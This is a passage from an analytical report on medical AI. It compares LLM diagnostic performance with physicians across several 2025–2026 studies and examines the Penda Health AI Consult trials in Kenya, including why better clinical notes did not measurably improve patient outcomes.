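Newer reasoning models did not show this weakness when Shidara, Prem and colleagues (2026) tested them on the same questions in *Advances in LLM Reasoning Enable Flexibility in Clinical Problem-Solving*. Claude Opus 4.1 scored 75%, nine points above the physicians, while the scores of GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 Fast were statistically indistinguishable from the physicians'. Claude's lead is about as large as the leading models' margin over the expert level on MedQA, although the study included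 only five physicians, too few to confirm it. There is no sign on this test that the lead shrinks when the usual rule fails. But the questions are public, so newer models may have seen some of them in training.

Shidara and colleagues also report that the leading models did better than physicians on the 20 questions that most of the physicians missed. Claude was reliably right on 55% of them, while the physicians' accuracy was 36%. The researchers chose these questions because physicians had missed them, which biases the comparison in the models' favor. Almost any capable candidate with different weaknesses would do better than the physicians on them.

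Kim and colleagues concede that doctors are unlikely to meet such cases and that the habits that lead to wrong answers on them are otherwise useful. Scanning every drowsy patient on blood thinners, for example, is a habit that fails when the patient has no brain, but a doctor will very rarely see such a patient. The questions test whether a model can override a rule, but how much that matters in a clinic depends on how often real patients require it.

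### Overlooking the fact that matters

In *MedEinst*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) used a far larger test with more ordinary illnesses. They started from simulated patients whose two leading diagnoses were almost equally likely, and had an LLM write each case as a first-person account. The LLM then replaced the few details that distinguished the two diagnoses, so that the correct answer switched. This produced 5,383 pairs of cases covering 49 diseases. Four physicians checked 1,500 pairs and approved 96.1%.

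GPT-5 diagnosed 54.3% of the original cases correctly. On the altered versions of those cases, it repeated the old diagnosis 51.9% of the time and gave the new one only 29% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro repeated the old diagnosis 60.9% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so 43.0% of the time. No doctors took this test either, and the low scores on the original cases suggest that many were hard to diagnose even before the change. Still, these models are from the same year as those that matched physicians on mARC-QA, so success on questions with a glaring exception did not extend to cases where the exception was subtle.

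The models McCoy and colleagues tested reacted too strongly to new facts, whereas in MedEinst, GPT-5 ignored the decisive detail entirely in more than 35% of its errors. These findings are compatible because the two tests present information differently. A script concordance test puts the new fact on its own line, so the candidate cannot overlook it and only has to judge what it changes. MedEinst places the decisive detail in the middle of a patient's story, so the candidate must notice that it matters before deciding how much.

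## Diagnosing emergency patients and difficult published cases

Diagnostic studies can score answers against the illness the patient turned out to have, so a high score doesn't depend on agreeing with a guideline or a panel. Many of the cases are also rare or atypical. AI systems have outperformed doctors on them, sometimes by a wide margin, and this is the strongest evidence against the argument that following protocols makes AI look more competent than it is.

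### Five written tests of o1-preview

*Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2026) reports six experiments with OpenAI's o1 series of reasoning models. Five used written cases, and the sixth used the records of real emergency patients.

The first experiment covered 143 clinicopathological conferences from the New England Journal of Medicine (NEJM). At these conferences, an expert receives a patient's history and first test results and reasons towards a diagnosis. *Towards Accurate Differential Diagnosis with Large Language Models* (2023) describes the published versions as puzzles that end in a definitive diagnosis confirmed by pathology.

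*Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (2024), a preprint by Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, reports that the model o1-preview listed the correct diagnosis in 78.3% of the cases and ranked it first in 52%. The difference between those figures could matter to a patient. In one case, the patient had an infection with the bacterium *Erysipelothrix rhusiopathiae*. The model ranked anthrax first, tularaemia second and the right answer third, and it earned full marks because the scale gives credit for the correct diagnosis anywhere on the list. The model also picked the correct next test in 87.5% of cases, and in another 11% its plan would have been helpful.

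The other four written experiments reused cases from earlier studies, which supplied the doctors' results.

| Task | Cases | o1-preview | Doctors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document the reasoning at four stages of a virtual consultation | 20 | Perfect marks on 78 of 80 write-ups | Attending physicians 28 of 80, residents 16 of 72 |
| Decide how to manage a patient | 5 | 89% (median) | 34% (median) |
| Diagnose a case and justify the diagnosis | 6 | 97% (median) | 74% (median) |
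| Estimate the probability of disease before and after a test | 5 | Slightly better than GPT-4 | Estimates varied far more than the models' |

These results are more mixed than they look. With only six cases, the lead on diagnosis and justification was not statistically significant. A panel of experts wrote the checklists used to grade the management answers, so that result is open to the same objections as HealthBench. In the virtual consultations, o1-preview documented its reasoning almost perfectly, but it did not list significantly more of the dangerous "cannot-miss" diagnoses than the doctors did.

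### Seventy-six emergency patients

For the sixth experiment, the researchers randomly selected patients who had come to the emergency room of Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center, a Boston teaching hospital, and were admitted. Two internists read each patient's entire record, including later visits, and settled on the final diagnosis. OpenAI's o1 and two other internists saw only what the record contained at each of three stages, and listed up to five possible diagnoses each time. The first two internists then graded the lists without being told who had written them, and could rarely tell a doctor's list from a model's.

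The published study included 76 patients. The table shows how many of them had the exact diagnosis, or one very close to it, on the list.

| Stage | o1 | Physician 1 | Physician 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triage by a nurse | 51 (67.1%) | 42 (55.3%) | 38 (50.0%) |
| Assessment by an emergency doctor | 55 (72.4%) | 47 (61.8%) | 40 (52.6%) |
| Admission to a ward or intensive care | 62 (81.6%) | 60 (78.9%) | 53 (69.7%) |

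o1's lead was largest at triage, when the patient record contained the least information, which suggests that AI doesn't need a complete, tidy case to do well. By admission, o1 was only two patients ahead of the better physician, and the differences were significant only at the first two stages.

The study compared o1 with only two physicians, so it can't show how a typical doctor would have done. The two physicians differed by seven patients at the last two stages, nearly as much as o1's lead over the better one at triage. The graders gave the same score to only 54% of the lists before reconciling their differences. Still, o1 scored higher than both physicians at every stage, and OpenAI has since released much stronger models.

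### Microsoft's simulated panel of doctors

In a case conference, doctors are given the facts already assembled. Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025) made the task harder in *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* by turning 304 NEJM cases into a game in which the player has to find the facts. The player starts with two or three sentences about the patient and, at each turn, can ask questions, order tests or commit to a diagnosis.

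A second model, the Gatekeeper, has the full case file and reveals a finding only when the player asks for it. If the player orders a test that the original report never mentioned, the Gatekeeper invents a plausible result, because answering "not available" would hint that the player was on the wrong track. Physicians reviewed 508 of its replies and agreed that none gave away the diagnosis. A third model scores the final answer from 1 to 5. A score of 4 or more counts as correct, meaning the patient's treatment would be largely the same as under the correct diagnosis.

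Microsoft's own system, the MAI Diagnostic Orchestrator (MAI-DxO), makes one LLM act as a panel of five doctors. The first keeps a ranked list of the three most likely diagnoses, and the second picks the tests that would best distinguish between them. The third argues against the leading diagnosis, the fourth objects to tests that are poor value, and the fifth checks the panel's work for consistency.

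One patient had drunk hand sanitiser while in hospital for alcohol withdrawal. OpenAI's o3, working alone, suspected a reaction to antibiotics, ordered a brain scan and other expensive tests, and reached the wrong diagnosis at a cost of $3,431. The panel, also running on o3, asked about hand sanitiser first. The simulated patient admitted drinking it, a blood test confirmed it, and the total cost was $795.

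| Player, 2025 preprint | Correct | Average cost per case |
|---|---|---|
| 21 generalist physicians | 19.9% | $2,963 |
| GPT-4o alone | 49.3% | $2,745 |
| o3 alone | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| MAI-DxO with o3, on a budget | 79.9% | $2,396 |
| MAI-DxO with o3, several panels combined | 85.5% | $7,184 |

Most of the lead over the physicians comes from o3 itself. The panel mainly saves money, though the version that scored 85.5% still spent more than twice as much as the physicians.

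*Science* published the peer-reviewed version on 22 October 2026. In it, the system solved 83% of the complex cases and the generalists 36%, according to Begeek's *DxO* (2026). The system's lead shrank from about 66 points to 47 between versions, mostly because the physicians' score nearly doubled. Such a large change in the human baseline makes the figure "four times as accurate as doctors" unreliable. Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026) described the system as more than twice as accurate. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) reports that the system also scored 80% on a separate set of emergency cases, but according to Begeek, the panel brought only limited gains in emergencies.

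### MIRA and eight common emergencies

MIRA is an AI agent that works inside a simulated hospital record system. It interviews a simulated patient, orders tests, makes a diagnosis, prescribes drugs and arranges surgery or admission. *Towards autonomous medical artificial intelligence agents* (Ferber, Hilgers and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 574 real cases from MIMIC-IV, a research database of patients treated at Beth Israel Deaconess between 2008 and 2019. The cases covered eight diagnoses, including appendicitis, pneumonia and pulmonary embolism (a blood clot in the lung). The answer key was the diagnosis code the hospital recorded at discharge.

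MIRA diagnosed 88.9% of the cases correctly. It missed only two of 148 appendicitis cases but scored 72.4% on pneumonia and 77.6% on urinary tract infections. Doctors also did comparatively badly on those two infections. A surgeon who removes an appendix can usually confirm the diagnosis, but diagnosing pneumonia depends more on how a doctor interprets the symptoms and the X-ray. Some of the apparent errors may therefore be reasonable disagreements with the recorded code.

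On a subset of 311 cases, Ferber and colleagues compared MIRA with two groups of doctors who had the same information. MIRA diagnosed 87.8% of the cases correctly, compared with 78.1% for four board-certified physicians and 71.1% for a group of four residents and two board-certified physicians.

The researchers had already removed many of the harder patients. They kept only admissions in which the emergency department's diagnosis matched the final one, so that the first 24 hours of data would be enough to solve the case. This excluded patients whom the emergency doctors had initially misdiagnosed. MIRA outperformed the doctors in the simulation, but it could not have outperformed the doctors who treated these patients, because those doctors, who had the advantage of seeing the patients in person, had reached a matching diagnosis in every case.

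### Were the doctors at a disadvantage?

In all three studies, the doctors worked under different conditions than in their ordinary jobs. Microsoft's physicians were 17 primary care doctors and four hospital generalists. They could not use search engines, textbooks or colleagues, because the cases are online and a search might have turned up the answer. They spent an average of 11.8 minutes on each case. In practice, a primary care doctor who suspected a rare cancer would refer the patient to a specialist. Nori and colleagues acknowledge this, and ask whether such a system should be compared with one doctor or a whole hospital team.

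Giving doctors a search engine would probably not close the gap. In two of Brodeur and colleagues' written experiments, the doctors in the table had their usual resources, including internet searches, but still scored far below o1-preview on patient management. Other doctors in the same earlier studies had GPT-4 and scored 41% on management and 76% on diagnosis, hardly more than doctors without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 42% and 92%. But a search engine or chatbot is a poor substitute for a specialist who has seen the disease before, and none of these studies gave the doctors one to consult.

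The emergency study used internists rather than emergency physicians. It is also unusual for doctors to diagnose from a nurse's triage note, since they can normally see the patient. Brodeur and colleagues point out that their study covers only text, whereas clinicians also use what they see and hear, such as how distressed a patient sounds.

MIRA's comparison groups were German, and Germany has no separate specialty of emergency medicine. They worked with American records in unfamiliar software. To make the task harder for MIRA, its designers removed the standard panels of blood tests, so it had to select each test from a list of 246. If the doctors faced the same list, as the identical conditions imply, they had to make dozens of separate choices to order what normally takes them one click. The board-certified physicians requested 28.3% of the blood tests that the hospital had run, while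 MIRA requested 51.1%. Some of MIRA's lead may therefore come from filling in a tedious form more thoroughly, which is useful in a hospital but is weak evidence of diagnostic skill.

### Familiar cases and tidy records

Models could score high on the NEJM puzzles because they memorized the published cases, but the evidence for this is weak. o1-preview was right in 79.8% of the conference cases from before its training cutoff and 73.5% of later ones. The percentages imply that only 34 cases were new, too few to rule out an advantage of ten points or more on the older cases. Microsoft ran a stronger check by holding back the 56 newest cases, most of which appeared after the models' training data ended. Its system did about as well on them as on the rest. The Boston emergency records are private, so they are very unlikely to have been in o1's training data. MIMIC-IV is available only to registered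 researchers, but Ferber and colleagues concede that they can't rule out some overlap with the training data.

In every study, clinicians had also prepared the information, which probably inflates the absolute scores more. One of Microsoft's cases opens with a man in hospital in Argentina with fever and breathing trouble, and mentions that his blood has an unusually high proportion of red cells. That summary comes from a published report written by people who already knew the diagnosis. A doctor seeing him would have had to work out which of his many test results deserved attention.

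MIRA's simulated patient answered from a history that a doctor had written for the discharge summary, so its replies were more orderly than a frightened person's would be. Ferber and colleagues checked 933 conversations and found none in which the patient revealed the diagnosis too early, although in 31 the patient mentioned earlier tests. *Auditable Clinical Support with Decision Agents* (2026), a follow-up study of a later version of MIRA, took the extra precaution of excluding admissions whose history disclosed the diagnosis.

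In the emergency study, the patient record included more of other clinicians' conclusions at each stage. The triage data included a nurse's presumptive diagnosis. The second stage added the emergency doctor's account of their decisions, and the third added the admitting team's assessment and plan. A model could raise its score at the later stages by adopting those doctors' conclusions. But this can't explain the model's lead at triage, because no doctor had written anything yet and both physicians it was compared with saw the same nurse's notes.

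### Rare diseases and patients who are well

In these studies, the models' lead over doctors was larger on rare diseases (47 points in Microsoft's published results) than on MIRA's eight common ones (about 10 points over board-certified physicians). We would expect the opposite if the models only matched protocols, though the comparison is rough because the studies used different models and doctors.

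A rare disease is not quite the same as an off-protocol case, though. Someone has usually described the disease in print, so a model trained on far more text than any doctor has read has an advantage in recognising it. Recognising so many rare diseases is valuable and takes more than applying a treatment rule, but it is a different ability from identifying when a rule would harm a particular patient.

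The cases also favor a system that looks for rare diseases. Microsoft's set contains no patients who are healthy or have a harmless complaint, and Brodeur and colleagues' emergency patients had all been ill enough to be admitted, so neither study can measure false alarms among such patients. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one in 1,000 patients with some symptom has a rare disease, and that a system catches 85% of them but wrongly suspects it in 5% of the others. Among 100,000 patients, it would correctly flag 85 and wrongly flag 4,995. Fewer than 2% of the flagged patients would have the disease, and the rest might undergo unnecessary scans or biopsies. The real false alarm rate could be much lower, but these studies don't establish it.

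### Why early lists look bad in other work

o1 did better than doctors at triage, while 21 models failed most of the early lists of possible diagnoses in the staged cases from the MSD Manual. Much of the difference comes from the scoring. If a patient with chest pain turns out to have a pulmonary embolism, a list of five diagnoses that includes it succeeds in the emergency study, whatever the other four are. The staged cases were marked all-or-nothing, so the same list would fail there if it left out any other diagnosis that the manual accepted as possible.

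The tasks also differed in purpose, since one was to identify what the patient has and the other was to identify what a careful doctor should keep in mind before knowing. Brodeur and colleagues' count of "cannot-miss" diagnoses is closer to the second, and on that measure o1-preview had no significant lead over doctors. The sample was small, with 16 to 18 responses per group, but the result suggests that the models' advantage over doctors is more in finding the correct diagnosis than in covering every dangerous possibility.

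Doctors did not take the staged test, and they might have failed just as often under that marking. At triage, o1's list lacked the diagnosis for 25 of the 76 patients, so its lead there does not mean it had mastered the task.

### From the diagnosis to the decision

Emergency doctors often have to act before they know the diagnosis. Brodeur and colleagues acknowledge that these doctors' decisions often centre on how urgent a case is, where the patient should go and what to do immediately. Two patients with the same pneumonia may need different care because one is frail and lives alone.

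MIRA was also tested on prescribing, which Ferber and colleagues scored against clinical guidelines. Its adherence was 35 percentage points higher than the board-certified physicians', while its lead on diagnosis was only about 10 points. The two measures aren't directly comparable, and some doctors may have skipped routine orders, such as intravenous fluids, that they would have given a real patient. Even so, if following written protocols makes AI look more competent than it is, we would expect MIRA to have a larger lead when scored against guidelines than when scored against the patient's actual illness, as it did here.

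In a further experiment, a modified MIRA decided whether to admit or discharge 80 constructed patients with pneumonia or pulmonary embolism. The answer key relied on two standard risk scores, which MIRA was not told to use. MIRA admitted all 38 patients who needed admission, but also nine of the 42 who could have gone home. Six of those nine were among the 20 pulmonary embolism patients suitable for discharge. Some excess caution is sensible, but the experiment doesn't show whether MIRA struck the right balance, because the researchers did not measure the burden of the extra admissions on patients or the hospital.

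None of these studies measured whether patients fared better, although a later trial in Kenyan clinics did. Microsoft plans to compare its system's recommendations with doctors' in a hospital, according to Begeek. The hospital is Beth Israel Deaconess, which also supplied the patients for the emergency study and MIRA. Even a good result there would not show how such systems perform in hospitals with different patients and records.

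## The Kenyan clinic trial: better records, no measurable change in patient outcomes

Penda Health runs 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Most patients there see a clinical officer, who has a three-year diploma and does much of the work a family doctor does elsewhere. In 2025 Penda gave about half of its officers an LLM tool called AI Consult and compared them with colleagues who did not have it, first in a study with OpenAI and then in a randomised trial. Both studies recorded the quality of the officers' notes and what happened to patients, so they can test the prediction that improvements in process do not lead to better outcomes.

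### How AI Consult checks a note

Each time the officer finishes a field in the electronic record, such as the symptoms, the diagnosis or the drugs, AI Consult sends the notes so far to OpenAI's GPT-4o, along with a summary of relevant guidelines and some sample responses. The model returns a colour, a reason and a suggested action. Green means no concern, and yellow shows a bell that the officer can open or ignore. Red opens a pop-up that the officer must acknowledge before continuing, but the officer still makes the decision.

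Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) reports that Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer, thought a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose had a cold. A yellow alert from the tool prompted her to check his heart because his heart rate was high. She heard an abnormal sound, and a specialist confirmed a heart defect. Njeri finds about half of the tool's recommendations helpful and says it helps officers remember protocols.

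In 2019 and 2020, Penda built decision trees into its records to help officers follow protocols for some common conditions. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025) report in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* that adherence to guidelines then rose from 40% to over 90% within a year. The officers still had significant weaknesses in history taking, diagnosis and treatment, because the trees covered only a narrow range of cases. Penda turned to an LLM to cover the rest.

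### Harmful advice that matched the guidelines

For *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, trained physicians reviewed 1,469 records from July to September 2024, when Penda was using an earlier version of the tool. The model's guidance on managing the patient agreed with local guidelines in 1,455 encounters (99%). The physicians also found actively harmful recommendations in 115 encounters (7.8%).

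The guidance departed from the guidelines in only 14 encounters, so at least 101 of the 115 encounters with harmful advice had passed the guideline check. A test that used the guidelines as its answer key would have given the tool 99% and missed most of the harmful advice. The model sometimes misread an acronym or a drug name, so some of that advice may not have come from following a rule where it did not fit.

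Officers copied 67 of the tool's harmful recommendations into their final notes. But its advice also led them to remove a risk from their own first draft in 118 encounters.

Penda's staff had earlier audited 100 of the tool's responses and found none unsafe. If 7.8% of responses were harmful, a random sample of 100 would include no harmful ones only about three times in 10,000. The two groups of reviewers therefore probably used different standards, unless the tool changed between the reviews.

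### Fewer errors, judged from the notes

Penda introduced the current version of AI Consult in January 2025 and randomly assigned it to half the officers in each of 15 clinics. Korom and colleagues report 39,849 visits in total, although their two groups add up to 39,579. A panel of 108 physicians, 29 of them from Kenya, graded the notes from 5,666 of these visits without knowing which officers had the tool.

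The table covers the main period, from March to mid-April. The error rates were calculated from the published relative reductions and the number of visits needed to avoid one error.

| Type of error | Without AI | With AI | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| History and examination | 28% | 19% | 31.8% |
| Tests | 35% | 31% | 10.3% |
| Diagnosis | 35% | 29% | 16.0% |
| Treatment | 57% | 49% | 12.7% |

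The physicians judged that more than half of the visits without AI involved a treatment error. Yet when Penda telephoned patients eight days later, only 4.3% of those who had seen an officer without the tool said they were not feeling better, compared with 3.8% of those whose officer had it. Chance could easily explain that difference, and only about 39% of patients answered the call. Most of the errors evidently had no effect that a patient would notice within a week, perhaps because many common infections clear up whatever the treatment.

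The physicians often disagreed about what counted as an error. Their agreement on treatment errors had a kappa of 0.22, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. With errors in about half of the visits, two physicians gave the same verdict roughly 61% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. This disagreement makes a difference between the groups harder to detect, but it doesn't favour either group because the physicians did not know who had the tool.

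The choice of grader affected the result more. The reduction in treatment errors rose from 12.7% to 21.5% when GPT-4.1 graded the notes, and to 19.1% when o3 did. Korom and colleagues acknowledge that this may be an example of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure becomes less reliable once people aim at it. The officers had already revised their notes to satisfy one OpenAI model, so other OpenAI models might well grade them higher.

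OpenAI funded the study and took part in the analysis, and several researchers work for OpenAI or Penda. The researchers still reported no significant difference in patient outcomes.

### The randomised trial

Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) then ran a larger test of patient outcomes, reported in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. They randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. The trial received funding from the Gates Foundation. OpenAI gave Penda computing credits and technical advice but had no role in the design or analysis.

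The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, meaning that the patient came back with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned care at a higher level, or had a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis, a wrong prescription or death. Research assistants called the patients on days 3 and 14. Kenyan family physicians then judged each reported event without knowing whether the officer had the tool.

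Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients in the AI group (102 of 4,693) and 2.0% of those in the group without AI (94 of 4,654). After adjustment for clinic and officer, the estimated odds of failure were 23% lower with AI (odds ratio 0.77, 95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). The interval includes 1, which would mean no difference, so the trial did not show a benefit.

### Why the adjusted figure points the other way

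Officers without AI had slightly better results in the raw figures, but those with AI had better results after adjustment, probably because the two groups of patients were unevenly spread across the clinics. At the Pipeline clinic, 585 patients saw an officer without the tool and 90 saw one with it. At Zimmerman, the numbers were 401 and 1,088.

Suppose treatment fails for 1% of patients at Pipeline and 4% at Zimmerman when officers work without AI, and the tool cuts both rates by a quarter. These failure rates are invented for illustration.

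| Clinic | Expected failures without AI | Expected failures with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Pipeline | 5.9 of 585 (1.0%) | 0.7 of 90 (0.75%) |
| Zimmerman | 16.0 of 401 (4.0%) | 32.6 of 1,088 (3.0%) |
| Both | 21.9 of 986 (2.2%) | 33.3 of 1,178 (2.8%) |

The tool helps at both clinics, but the combined figures make it look harmful because most of the patients it was used for came from the clinic with more failures. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox. Adjusting for clinic mostly removes the distortion by comparing patients who went to the same clinic.

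The adjusted figure is therefore the better estimate, but it depends on a statistical model. It doesn't justify Michigan Public's description of a "23% decrease in treatment failures", because the number of failures was higher with AI. Agweyu and colleagues add that the estimates favoured the tool at 14 of the 16 clinics, but their method pulls each clinic's estimate towards the overall average, so these are not 14 separate confirmations.

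The researchers' best estimate is five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a range from 13 fewer to one more. A reduction of five per 1,000 would still be worthwhile. It would mean one fewer failure for every 200 patients, and at 4 cents per patient the model would cost about $8 for each failure avoided, not counting software and training.

### Better plans on paper, similar care for fever and blood pressure

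The notes improved much more clearly than patient outcomes. Family physicians reviewed 2,000 notes, and the odds of a better rating with AI were 1.71 times as high for the recorded treatment plan and 1.74 times as high for the diagnosis. If 70% of treatment plans were appropriate without the tool, an odds ratio of 1.71 would raise that share to about 80%.

The University of Birmingham, where several of the researchers work, announced the trial under the headline *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*. The headline refers to the ratings of the notes. The trial also measured what officers did for patients with particular conditions, and the tool made no clear difference to that.

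| Measure | Without AI | With AI | Adjusted odds ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct antibiotic decision for a patient with fever | 79 of 170 (46%) | 61 of 145 (42%) | 0.86 (0.48–1.55) |
| Malaria drugs given without a positive test | 7 of 29 (24%) | 6 of 30 (20%) | 0.76 (0.17–3.43) |
| New diagnosis of high blood pressure | 153 of 2,783 (5.5%) | 132 of 2,799 (4.7%) | 0.85 (0.67–1.08) |
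| Treatment started after that diagnosis | 36 of 153 (24%) | 23 of 132 (17%) | 0.68 (0.37–1.23) |
| Malnutrition diagnosed in a child under five | 43 of 120 (36%) | 49 of 130 (38%) | 0.91 (0.50–1.64) |
| Child referred to a nutritionist | 35 of 120 (29%) | 44 of 130 (34%) | 1.14 (0.61–2.13) |

Most of these groups are too small to rule out a useful improvement. The exception is the group for high blood pressure diagnosis, which has more than 5,500 patients. The upper end of its interval is an 8% rise in the odds of a diagnosis.

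This poses a problem for the inflation argument as well as for the tool. Guidelines cover fever, malaria and high blood pressure in detail, so a rule-matching AI should help most with these conditions. If the tool made officers better at following protocols, the effect was too small to detect in the care they gave these patients.

One result that favoured the tool was antibiotic spending, which was about 15 cents lower per patient with AI, more than the model's 4-cent cost. Officers prescribed antibiotics to patients with fever about as often in both groups, so the saving may have come from choosing cheaper drugs. The researchers ran this analysis after the trial ended, so it is weaker evidence than the planned comparisons.

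### Were treatment failures too rare?

The researchers designed the trial to detect a halving of treatment failures, from 2% to 1%, but few medical interventions work that well across a whole clinic. On the same assumptions, detecting a fall of about a quarter would take roughly 45,000 patients, nearly five times as many as the trial enrolled. Bilal Mateen, one of the researchers, told NPR that a trial would need about 139,000 people. He may have meant a trial of rarer events, such as hospital admission and death, for which the published paper gives a figure of more than 100,000. Only 14 patients with AI and 17 without had such events.

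The small number of failures best explains why the result was not significant. If the odds of failure had fallen as much as the odds of a poorly rated plan, the odds ratio would have been 1 ÷ 1.71 ≈ 0.58, just inside the trial's interval. The trial therefore can't confirm the prediction that improvements in process don't improve outcomes, although it makes a large improvement in outcomes unlikely.

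Rarity doesn't explain the blood pressure result, however, because that comparison had enough patients to reveal even a fairly small improvement.

### Advice that officers did not follow

The tool could help patients only if officers acted on its advice. The reviewing physicians examined 1,000 red alerts and considered 92% of them safe and appropriate, or mostly so. Officers fully followed the advice in 19.5% of cases, partly followed it in 57.3% and ignored it in 23.2%. The reviewers thought the officer's decision was justified in only 28.4% of cases.

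Some of those officers may have had good reasons. In Korom and colleagues' survey, one officer complained of getting red alerts for prescribing injections even when the notes said the patient was vomiting and couldn't keep any medicine down. Preferring tablets to injections is a sensible rule, but an officer who overrides the alert for such a patient is exercising judgment. Still, officers often didn't follow good advice, unless most of the disputed decisions were of this kind and the reviewers missed it.

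The earlier study suggests that the tool's effect depends on whether officers act on its alerts. In the first month, officers with the tool left red alerts unresolved almost as often as those without it, and treatment errors fell by only 4.3%, which could be due to chance. Penda then coached the officers and showed them how they ranked against their colleagues. By the end, about 20% of visits with the tool had an unresolved red alert, compared with 40% without it, and the reduction in treatment errors over this period was 12.7%. The randomised trial added no such incentives.

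Even with the coaching, the difference in the share of patients who felt better was only half a percentage point. That matches the trial's estimate of five per 1,000, although the two studies measured different things. The agreement is slight evidence that the tool has a small benefit.

A good model can lose even more of its advantage when the user has no medical training. In the Oxford study by Bean, Payne and colleagues, *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, published in February 2026, 1,298 people in the UK read one or two medical scenarios and decided what might be wrong and where to seek help. Three older models, including GPT-4o, named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time when given the full scenario. People using those models did so less than 34.5% of the time, and people who used a search engine or their own knowledge did better. The researchers read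 30 conversations closely and found that the user's first message left out important details in 16 of them. Users also often failed to repeat a correct suggestion that the model had made. The models' scores on licensing questions about the same topics were largely unrelated to how well people did with their help.

### When better notes are not better care

The reviewers in both Penda studies saw only what the officers had written. An officer who asked about a symptom but didn't record it looked careless, so a prompt to write it down would have improved the rating without changing the care. By the end of the 2025 study, officers with the tool wrote notes of about 600 characters, compared with 490 for those without it. Fuller notes had more chances to satisfy the reviewers, much as fuller answers have more chances to meet HealthBench's checklists. In the trial, officers could also copy the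 model's suggestions into the record, so the reviewers may sometimes have been grading GPT-4o's own words.

Some of the improvement was probably real. Officers in the 2025 study spent a median of 16.4 minutes on each visit with the tool and 13.0 without it, and the extra time was concentrated in visits where the tool responded most often. Njeri's discovery of a heart defect was also more than a change in wording.

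Patients' behaviour is also an imperfect measure. Korom and colleagues found that 7.9% of patients who received inappropriate drugs went elsewhere for care, compared with 12.3% of those who received only appropriate ones. Some patients presumably wanted an antibiotic they did not need and went elsewhere to get it, so an officer who correctly refused could look worse on an outcome measure that counts return visits.

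### Process scores and deaths in American hospitals

Hospitals had a similar problem with process measures long before LLMs. Since 2004, nearly all American acute care hospitals have reported how often they give recommended care, such as aspirin for a heart attack or prompt antibiotics for pneumonia. *Hospital Performance Measures and Quality of Care* (Werner, Bradlow and Asch, 2008) summarises research comparing these scores with deaths at 3,657 hospitals.

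The researchers compared hospitals at the 75th percentile for each measure with those at the 25th. For heart attacks, 30-day mortality differed by only 0.6 percentage points, and one-year mortality by 1.2. For heart failure, the differences were at most 0.1 points.

Researchers at Harvard and Brigham and Women's Hospital reached a more favourable conclusion from the same scheme. They found that high-scoring hospitals had 7% to 15% lower odds of death, according to the Commonwealth Fund's *The Inverse Relationship Between Mortality Rates and Performance* (2007). The findings are compatible because the same difference can sound small or large depending on how it is stated. If one patient in ten dies, 10% lower odds of death reduces the death rate by about 0.9 percentage points.

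Werner and colleagues also compared the observed differences in mortality with those expected from clinical trials of the measured treatments. For most of the heart attack measures, the observed difference was three times larger. Giving aspirin on time accounts for only part of the lower mortality, and the rest presumably comes from other things well-run hospitals do, such as noticing sooner when a patient gets worse.

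When a hospital scores well because its staff are good, the score also reflects care that nobody measured. If a tool like AI Consult prompts staff to complete the measured steps, it may raise the score without changing the unmeasured care. Going by the heart attack figures, patients would then get roughly a third of the benefit that the higher score suggests. The same caution applies to the link between doctors' exam scores and patient deaths.

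### Would a newer model do better?

GPT-4o was already an old model when the trial began. Penda chose it for the 2025 study largely because it was fast, and officers need an alert before they explain the plan to the patient. Models released since make fewer factual errors and score far higher on most medical tests. Agweyu and colleagues describe their result as a benchmark for its time and expect newer versions to reason better.

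A stronger model could help most with the problems that GPT-4o missed. In the 2025 study, for example, the tool did not warn an officer about a drug that is unsafe in early pregnancy, and it missed a positive test for a stomach infection. But reviewers already approved of 92% of the red alerts, so better advice alone would not get officers to follow it. A model that only reads the notes also cannot act on a symptom nobody recorded.

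### Other trials that followed patients

Few other studies of AI in primary care have measured patient outcomes. Jain, Wu and Wang (2026), in *Real-World Effectiveness of AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support in Primary Care*, found ten studies published by the end of 2025 that tested AI in routine care. Most tested narrow prediction models rather than LLMs. One system that reads heart tracings increased the share of patients newly diagnosed with a weakly pumping heart from 1.6% to 2.1%. Only two trials measured outcomes that matter directly to patients, and neither showed a benefit. In one, a trial of a tool for physiotherapists, patients who had usual care did better on a measure of physical function.

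A newer trial of an LLM tool measured diagnostic accuracy but not patient outcomes. According to Yesil Science's *AI did not improve doctors' diagnostic accuracy* (2026), 82 physicians diagnosed difficult rheumatology cases and then revised their answers using either a certified AI tool or ordinary search. Accuracy rose from 22.2% to 33.3% with the AI and from 23.3% to 35.0% with search. The physicians using AI took less than half as long as those using search.

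The most encouraging result on patient outcomes comes from a hospital alert that is not an LLM. *Artificial intelligence (AI)-triggered rapid response notifications were associated with lower mortality* (Xi, 2026) summarises a study by Nahass and colleagues of a machine-learning system that automatically called the hospital's rapid response team. The researchers found fewer deaths among inpatients, although other changes at the hospital could have contributed. Unlike AI Consult, this system did not rely on a busy clinician to act on a pop-up. Its patients were also far more likely to die than those at Penda's clinics, so a benefit was much easier to detect.

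## Insurance: coverage denials and what appeals reveal

Penda had to phone its patients to find out how they were doing, but health insurers hear from some dissatisfied customers when they appeal denials. The appeals data raise real doubts about denials, but they can't show that one insurer's algorithm is wrong 90% of the time, as critics have used them to claim.

### How an insurer decides

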